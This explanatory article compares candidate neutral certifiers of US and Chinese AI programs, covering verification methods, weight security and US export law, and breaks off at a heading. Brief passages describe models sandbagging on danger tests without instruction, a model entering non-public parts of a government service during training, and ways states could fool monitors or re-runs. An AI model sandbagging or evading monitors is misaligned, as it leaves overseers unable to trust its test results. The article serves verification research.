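# Who could certify US and Chinese AI programs: the candidate neutral intermediaries compared

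## What a neutral certifier would be asked to do

A neutral certifier of AI programs would be a third party, controlled by neither the United States nor China, that examines advanced AI work in both countries and reports whether agreed claims about it are true. No such body exists as of December 2026. The best-known precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. For AI, the candidates are a new agency of that kind, United Nations bodies, neutral states such as Switzerland or Singapore, the government institutes that test AI models, and private auditing firms. The alternative is mutual inspection, in which each country's officials visit the other's sites.

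Certification is a separate job from verification, which means gathering and checking evidence that a state is keeping a commitment. The certifier issues the resulting statement and vouches for it, even where others supplied some of the evidence.

### What an advanced AI program consists of

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the work of building them, depends on chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under US licence was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Data centres house the chips and supply power and cooling. A hundred thousand H200s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as a hundred thousand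 American homes.

A training run is the long calculation that turns this hardware, together with data and code, into a model. Developers measure its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. A hundred thousand H200s running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days would perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This processing power is called compute, whether it is used to train a model or to run a finished one.

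The training run produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The staff also know which methods worked and which failed, and that knowledge leaves with them at the end of each day.

An AI program's buildings, chips and power lines are hard to hide from an inspector and hard to steal. Its weights and know-how are easy to move and leave few traces, and they are also what each country least wants the other to have.

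### Why a state might want a third party's word

A government that slows down alone may hand its rival the lead. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The pseudonymous blogger josefely (2026) starts from the same problem in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, then turns to methods of verification.

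Suppose a state's payoff is R if both countries hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it alone holds back. Suppose also that it prefers joint restraint to a lone lead (R > T), and racing alongside its rival to holding back alone (P > S). Holding back then has the higher expected payoff if the state thinks the probability that its rival is also holding back is above (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is two thirds. Honest certification could raise a doubtful government's estimate above that threshold.

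If the state prefers leading alone to mutual restraint, then in a single round it does better by racing, however confident it is that its rival is complying. Certification can still help by catching cheating early, which shortens the time a cheat holds its lead before the rival starts racing too. Washington's public position looks closer to this harder case. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

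A state may also fear an attack on its own program. If one government believed that a data centre in the other country was about to produce a decisive weapon, it might be tempted to sabotage the data centre or even strike it. The suspected government would then benefit from a credible statement about its own program, even if it learned nothing about the other side's.

Either government could let the rival's officials inspect its AI program, but they would report home everything they saw. National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts) don't require admitting foreigners, but they are much better at finding a building than at establishing what runs inside it. A third party could in principle inspect the program closely and report only its conclusion, though both governments would then have to trust the certifier.

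### Three sample claims

What a certifier would certify depends on a bargain that nobody has negotiated. Three sample claims cover the main kinds of assurance the two governments might want, and a candidate is only as useful as the claims it could certify:

1. No training run at declared data centres exceeded an agreed limit.
2. There is no large undeclared data centre.
3. The most capable model passed agreed danger tests before its developer put it to use internally.

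The training-limit claim concerns known sites. A state lists them, and the certifier checks that no training run at any of them exceeded, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster of a hundred thousand H200s described above would cross that line in about 29 days, so an inspector who came once a year would depend entirely on records. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one run, because a developer can pause training, move the half-trained weights to another site and continue there. The limit would become outdated as better methods produce more capable models from runs of the same size.

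No number of visits to declared sites can prove the claim that a country has no undeclared data centres. The evidence has to come from satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and intelligence. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, so a finding that covered only Chinese territory would miss a large training run on rented machines elsewhere. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict the chips those centres use. The training limit depends heavily on the claim about undeclared data centres, because a state could keep every declared site under the limit and do the large run at an undeclared one.

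The danger-test claim concerns the model itself. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The certifier would need to run agreed evaluations, or watch someone else run them, and confirm that the tested model was the one the developer went on to use. The tests would have to happen before internal use, not just before public release, because a model can do damage without reaching a customer. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. The case also shows a problem with the sample claim, because the incident happened during training and evaluation, when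 a test after training would have been too late.

Most leading American models are closed, while Chinese companies pursue wide adoption of open ones, as ABC News notes. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can test them, and they no longer need protection from theft. Such a model would need a certifier only in the weeks before publication.

### The four tests

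The first requirement for any candidate is technical competence, which means staff, computing power and a record of testing frontier models. Each is checkable. The checks are how many of the body's employees have evaluated such models, whether it has published results on models at or near the frontier, whether it had access to them before release, and whether it has the machines to run them. A model with a trillion two-byte weights needs the memory of at least fifteen H200s just to load. Competence also varies by claim. Someone skilled at probing a model for dangerous knowledge may not know how to read a data centre's power logs, and neither skill helps much with satellite images.

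Perceived neutrality depends on what Washington and Beijing have said and done about a body, not on how the body describes itself. The evidence is in official statements, votes, funding, membership, secondments, sanctions and refusals to attend. The two governments can disagree about the same body. UN certification, for example, might reassure Beijing but put off Washington. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China wants the UN to be the main channel of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

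Security against espionage depends on whether the certifier's own employees, its host state, its employees' home governments, its suppliers or outside hackers could steal or leak what it learns. Model weights are the most obvious target, but other information is sensitive too. An attacker could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets, which matters a good deal to a state that sought certification because it feared an attack. Even a tester with no access to the weights collects a model's answers, and a rival with enough of those answers could train an imitation. The US already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, ABC News reports.

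Suspicion of spying can do harm even if it is never proven. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and the report led to a board inquiry at the company, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets. Inspectors with access to both countries' laboratories could expect at least that much scrutiny.

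A certifier would need the legal right to enter sites, demand data and publish its results. A treaty, a national law or a contract might grant these rights, but they would have to hold in both countries, even when the certifier is about to report something embarrassing. The right to publish is easy to overlook. If an inspector needs the host's consent to report a breach, the host can block the report, even if the inspector may go anywhere.

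These tests conflict. A certifier usually needs closer access to get better evidence, but closer access also exposes more information that could be stolen. A certifier that sees almost nothing is very safe, but its certificate provides little assurance.

### Where the two governments stand

The US and Chinese governments have a dialogue and have promised to warn each other about accidents, but neither has agreed to third-party certification of its AI programs.

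On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed the warning system, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent spoke of moving from opacity towards transparency between the two leading AI powers. According to China's Commerce Ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue under that mechanism at the September trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

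Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping then met in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both sides announced a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November, but mentions no provision for inspection or certification. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's Foreign Ministry calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". EconoTimes noted that by mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert.

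An incident channel falls far short of certification because the government that has the accident decides whether to report it, and nobody verifies its reports or checks for accidents it didn't report.

Bessent went somewhat further on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and that he warned against illusions about their differences. This is the closest either government has come to any of the sample claims, but it falls short of the danger-test claim. Neither side would learn from an exchange of methods whether a particular model passed, and a developer can use a model internally for months before a pre-release test.

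The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said that both men favoured at least minimal safety measures. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. A certifier could not work from that statement, because every sample claim depends on a definition.

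Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Xinhua's account of the meeting omits it. So even the firmest reported AI commitment between the two countries currently has no public text against which anyone could check compliance.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so the leaders' own conversation may have been the entire dialogue, or officials may have met without announcing it. No public report of a separate session had appeared by early December. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) surveys recent contacts and covers military talks in Washington and Shanghai that month, but no AI session.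 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

American sceptics make two different objections. David Sacks, who stepped down as White House AI "czar" in March 2026 and now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, doubts China's will, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that China is "not going to stop". In May, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he had called talks with Beijing worth exploring but expected limited results because each country still has to protect itself from the other. If Sacks is right, there would be no training limits to certify.

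Beijing has given him some support. It has rejected calls to slow development, according to an analyst in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. China's official statements are less direct. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But Amodei had also argued for keeping US chip restrictions on China, so the ministry was rejecting both together. Washington has not offered equal and verified limits, and it is unknown how Beijing would respond if it did. Trump has also resisted calls to slow down, arguing that it would help China catch up. For now, this resistance on both sides favours the danger-test claim, which obliges neither country to build less.

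The other objection is technical. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI-risk firm Gladstone AI, tells the podcaster Liron Shapira that he expects a lethal AI accident to drive Trump to seek a halt from Xi, but that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. He also regards a treaty as a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, which is a problem for any certifier whose right of entry depends on one. His technical point is strongest against the claim about undeclared data centres, because a halt means no large run anywhere in the country, including at unlisted sites. It has less force against a limit at declared sites, where inspectors know which buildings to enter.

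## What a certifier must see, and how to limit what it can take away

An inspector at a declared data centre can count the chips and read the electricity meter, but neither figure shows what the chips were calculating. To find that out, the inspector needs more access to the code, the data and the weights, and how much more depends on the claim being checked.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, breaks the job into four questions. Did each model come from the code and data that its developer declared? Does it have the properties the rules require? Do the declared calculations account for all the work that known data centres did? Is anyone hiding other data centres, or large scattered collections of chips? The training-limit claim depends mostly on accounting for the work done in known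 data centres. The danger-test claim depends mostly on establishing a model's origin and properties, and the claim about undeclared data centres depends entirely on the search for hidden chips.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What an inspector could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts at declared sites | Training limit; undeclared data centres | The size and location of a country's computing stock |
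| Electricity use | Training limit; undeclared data centres | How busy each site is and, from detailed readings, clues to training methods |
| Workload records | Training limit | Code, data sources, settings and research plans |
| Network traffic inside a data centre | Training limit | In readable form, customers' data and the weights themselves |
| Access to the model | Danger tests | Enough answers to train an imitation or, with access to the files, the weights |
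| Staff interviews | All three | Methods, failed experiments and the names of people worth recruiting |
| Satellite images, chip sales and factory records | Undeclared data centres | Little from images; from sales records, suppliers and military customers |

Workload records are the cheapest way to learn what a site has been doing, but the developer writes them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states more generally that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are outside checks, and Baker and colleagues rate them the most ready to use because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about any cheating, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

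Satellite images are of limited help in finding undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, cites a single open-source analysis as evidence that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H200 for this purpose. Smaller sites may also be detectable, but the overview lists active concealment among the problems that researchers have barely investigated. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days, so a state could break the example limit using one site near the smallest size that analysts have shown they can detect.

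Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips. Few companies make them, so the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while improving methods of distributed training let many modest data centres work as one. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which the United States and China would lead, also relies on chip tracking to enforce its limits on training.

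Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all of these checks are feasible in about a year. Accredited private auditors could carry out some of them. But the checks support American export controls, so they don't cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers. A certifier would also need production records from those factories, and Beijing has obvious reasons not to hand them over.

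### What chip counts and electricity reveal

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a site carried out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the example limit. An H200 at 40 per cent of full speed delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then:

- 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹² ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 29 million chip-days
- 29 million chip-days ÷ 100,000 chips = about 289 days

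At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the run would use about a terawatt-hour of electricity. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time but leave total electricity use roughly the same, so the inspector can check meter readings against a single electricity total for the whole run, however the developer schedules it.

Chip counts and meter readings are most useful for ruling things out. Even at full theoretical speed, the run would take 11.6 million chip-days and roughly 0.4 terawatt-hours. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years, so it could not have done the run alone in one year. Some training uses lower-precision arithmetic, which an H200 performs about twice as fast, so a cautious inspector would halve these minimums.

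Total electricity use can't distinguish ten permitted runs of 10²⁶ FLOP from one forbidden run of 10²⁷, because both occupy the same chips for the same 289 days and use the same amount of electricity. A site that spent those months answering customers' questions might show a similar total. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably separate training from other work when a state is trying to disguise the training, though temporary access to the code would help.

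The certifier can narrow the gap by compute accounting, adding up the declared jobs and comparing the sum with what the chips could have done. In a year, the 100,000 chips could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 8 per cent of that, so the certifier has to account for more than 92 per cent of the site's capacity. If a developer could link ten such sites and split the run across them, the certifier would have to account for more than 99 per cent at each. The certifier also has to estimate capacity correctly. If the developer's engineers quietly reached 50 per cent of full speed while the certifier assumed 40, the estimate would miss about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the limit. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems.

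How much unexplained capacity to tolerate is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes how Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to police a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections gave spies an opening. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. The article argues that AI makes the problem worse, because better analysis of the same logs both catches more cheating and reveals more secrets.

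### A jointly checked data centre

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Much verification research aims for the reverse, technology that lets a certifier confirm a claim while seeing less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western scholars, distinguishes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, oversight relies on people who examine a developer's work, proof on mathematics that an outsider can check, and infrastructure on trusted equipment in or around the data centre.

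A jointly checked data centre is infrastructure that both governments have inspected and neither controls alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, combine it with special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. One way to use it would be to re-run samples of declared work:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals and logs the code and data used in between.
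2. It gives the certifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short string computed from a file; it changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't disclose the contents.
3. The certifier later picks some intervals at random, and the developer sends the full records for those intervals, encrypted, to the joint facility.
4. The facility repeats the calculation and compares its result with the saved weights. Only "match" or "no match" leaves the building, and the operators wipe the machines.

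Checking a random sample of records keeps the amount of re-running manageable. Suppose the site above hides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by falsifying 8 per cent of a year's records. If a re-run always exposes a false record, the chance that fifty random checks would find none is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. If each record covered 100 chip-days of work, the fifty checks would take 5,000 chip-days, or ten days on 500 chips.

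A re-run may not always expose a false record. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the facility has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat could try to stay within that tolerance. A state might instead tamper with the facility's hardware before delivery, to falsify results or to copy what the other side sends.

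Nobody has built such a facility for the two governments. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. The work under way is much smaller. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines re-running with network monitors on one rack of H200s.

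### Network monitors and secure chips

Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and a sealed device on the cables can record that traffic. To limit what it reveals, the device can keep only fingerprints (hashes) of the data, which the certifier later compares with those the declared job should have produced. The device therefore works best when the certifier can also re-run the job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust, which would remove one of the hardest procurement problems. The method supplies evidence of what the chips did, but someone still has to check that evidence against the rules.

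Another design limits the rate of traffic without examining its content. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from users, but not the updates that chips must share when thousands of them train a model together. A full set of updates for a trillion-weight model is about two terabytes, while a page of text is a few kilobytes. The certifier would need to inspect the cables but would not need access to the code.

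A state could defeat a monitor by routing traffic around it, tampering with the device or disguising forbidden work as permitted work. Better methods of training over slow connections would also make the speed limit less effective. Baker and colleagues think some monitors could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification tools on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers. The attackers will publish failures as well as successes, and those results will be more useful to a prospective certifier than another design paper.

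Secure chips put the monitor inside the processor. Some current chips can run a job in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. The chip then signs a statement of which code and weights it ran. For the danger-test claim, matching statements from the evaluation and from later use would show that the developer had not switched models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces related tools to protect weights and users' data, so the technology also has a commercial purpose.

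Baker and colleagues believe that functions built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but they also find severe security problems. The chip sits in a building controlled by the state it monitors, and if that state's engineers extract the chip's secret signing key, they can forge its statements. A manufacturer could also hide a flaw in the design, and Beijing would have to accept that risk from American chip designers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-funded state. They are more hopeful about a separate secure processor, fitted beside an existing chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

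### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the checker doesn't have to trust the machine that did the computation. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights, and then produces a proof that a particular answer came from those weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing else about the weights. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data, so the idea has support in China as well as in American laboratories.

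Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for provable inference, in November 2026. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developer spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds, so either government could check the proofs itself.

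Help Net Security puts the overhead of producing proofs at about 72 times the normal computation per chip. A certifier could limit the extra computation to about 7 per cent by asking for proofs of one answer in a thousand, chosen after the developer had given it. The prototype's proofs cover only a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A mismatch of that kind doesn't show that anyone swapped models, so it would be a poor basis for accusing a government. The prototype's code is an unmaintained research release.

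Some proof systems can leak a model's weights, so a certifier that chose the wrong one could give away a model without ever accessing the weights file. *Sable* (2026) describes a system suited to models whose weights are already public, because a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, and the design in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), intended for commercial services, hides the weight-dependent values anew in every proof, so leakage does not build up from one proof to the next.

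These systems prove answers from a finished model, so they are far more useful for checking the danger-test claim than the training limit. If proving a training run carried the same overhead, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need another 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the proof. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as suggesting only that proofs could "contribute to a toolkit" for checking limits on the pace of development. Even if a proof is sound, a state could evade it by running a different model on chips that the certifier doesn't know about.

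### Testing on the developer's premises

For the danger-test claim, the simplest way to protect the weights is to leave them with the developer. The certifier brings its tests to the developer, runs them on the developer's machines under supervision and leaves with an agreed summary. Arms inspectors call such arrangements managed access, which includes escorted routes, covered equipment and other agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The certifier also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who learns them in advance can train a model to pass.

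This method needs no new hardware and could begin as soon as both sides agreed. It also exposes more than the other methods, because a good tester wants to know how the developer trained the model, what tools it can use and how it behaves without its safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Amodei went further in his September essay and proposed giving an outside evaluator employee-level access during training. Neither country's rules currently require this. An evaluator with that access could catch incidents during training, such as the one at the Australian statistics service, but could also learn much of what the staff know.

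A developer could cheat by presenting a weaker model, withholding the tools that make it dangerous, or training it to underperform on tests (sandbagging). Secure chips and proofs can address the first by tying the tested weights to the weights in use. They don't address sandbagging, which a model may also do without instruction from its developer. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares the difficulty to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

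### How secure the certifier would have to be

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the states with the best hackers, and SL5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

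Any certifier's machine that handled closed weights would need SL5 security. A joint data centre that received work from both countries would be a more valuable target than any single developer, and the two most likely thieves would be its own clients, both leading cyber powers. According to the RAND study, defending weights against such attackers would take years of further investment. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. That is a commentator's judgment, but if he is right, a certifier could not reach SL5 by copying the developers' defences.

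It is better for a certifier to hold as little as possible. If it keeps only hashes and verdicts, it has no model weights for anyone to steal, and SL4 might be enough to protect the site lists and inspection schedules on its office systems. But the RAND levels measure protection against theft, and a certifier also has to prevent forgery. An attacker who changed "no match" to "match" would make the certificate worthless without stealing anything.

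### Where the choice of certifier still matters

If a proof or a sealed device gives an answer that each government can check on its own computers, it matters less where the certifier has its headquarters and what nationality its staff are. This applies mainly to checking the training limit and whether the tested model is the one in use. Washington and Beijing might eventually need no intermediary for those checks. They would need to trust the equipment instead, so it would matter more who designed it, who built it and whether both sides' engineers had tried to break it. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss mutually trusted research and development.

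None of this will be much help to a certifier appointed next year. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and network-based methods until research makes substantial progress. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in his review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. Until those tools exist, it matters a good deal whom the inspectors work for.

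The choice of certifier will still matter for undeclared data centres, where someone has to judge whether an unexplained power line and a gap in chip sales records justify accusing a government. If most of the satellite images and intelligence came from Washington, Beijing would have reason to question the finding, even if the people who signed it were neutral.

Danger tests leave the most to human judgment. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, as Help Net Security recounts, inspectors used neutron readings to tell the prohibited Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. A model's weights give off no comparable signal of what it will do. A proof can establish that a particular model scored 12 per cent on a particular test, but not that the test was good, that the model showed its full ability or that 12 per cent is safe. *AI Researchers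 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human oversight remains critical until everyone accepts formal definitions of the prohibited capabilities. The paper is about military systems, but its argument applies equally to a civilian model that might help someone build a weapon. To certify the results of danger tests, a certifier needs evaluators whose competence both governments respect, and an agreement would have to settle in advance who decides when two evaluators interpret the same results differently.

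## What American and Chinese law let an outside inspector see

An evaluator respected by both governments would still need permission to inspect AI programs. Both countries can treat letting a foreigner see sensitive technology as an export, and China can also treat it as espionage. An agreement between the two governments would not automatically change these laws. An American company could still refuse to admit inspectors until they had a warrant, and a Chinese company that admitted them without state approval could be committing an offence.

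### American export controls reach inspectors

American export controls also apply inside the United States. Under *Export*, a definition in the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it. Lawyers call this a deemed export. BIS's *Release* counts any visual inspection or conversation that reveals the technology. A foreign inspector may therefore receive an export by reading training code over an engineer's shoulder, or by being told in an interview why an earlier run failed.

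The rules treat the export as going to the inspector's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born inspector who has since become Swiss counts as Swiss. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. International organisations count as foreign, so a certifier could not avoid the rules by sending only Americans who reported to a headquarters abroad.

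Whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information from the rules, and that exclusion should cover a model whose weights anyone can download. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the closed weights of the most advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce the listing. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An inspector arriving in December would therefore face no standing export control written specifically for weights, but Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

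It did so on 12 June 2026, in a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Freifeld's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. Anthropic understood that a method of getting round Fable's safeguards had prompted the order, and thought the method trivial.

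On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from its order, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The order lasted eighteen days, but its legal theory could affect a certifier for much longer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new in two ways. Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had dealt with weights or source code. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although three BIS advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers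 sued, but the order's withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide.

If Commerce's theory is right, the department can require a licence for a foreign evaluator who only types questions into a model and has no access to its weights. The June order applied to every foreign person regardless of country, so on its face it included the British government testers who had helped Anthropic examine Fable's safeguards before launch.

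As conditions for ending the order, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future ones and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Any promise an American developer made to a certifier would be subject to the same reservation.

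Lutnick also specified that nobody needed a licence for a "deemed reexport" of the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A deemed reexport happens when someone abroad passes controlled American technology to a person of another nationality. A certifier in Geneva with American, Chinese and Swiss staff could run into that rule whenever one employee passed another a file on an American model. The legal risk is much smaller if the file contains only a verdict.

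The November rule creates a further problem for a jointly checked data centre, because it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with remote computing above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 chips. A facility that re-ran Chinese developers' work would stay below the threshold with 500 H200s but exceed it with 1,000. Commerce might decide that checking a company's work doesn't count as providing computing "to or for" that company, but a certifier would want written confirmation.

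WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. So Commerce twice widened its reading of its own powers in 2026 without a new statute. It could also loosen the rules by writing a licence exception for an AI certifier, like the existing one for items that the IAEA and the international chemical weapons inspectorate need for official inspections. A later secretary could cancel the new exception.

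### Classified work

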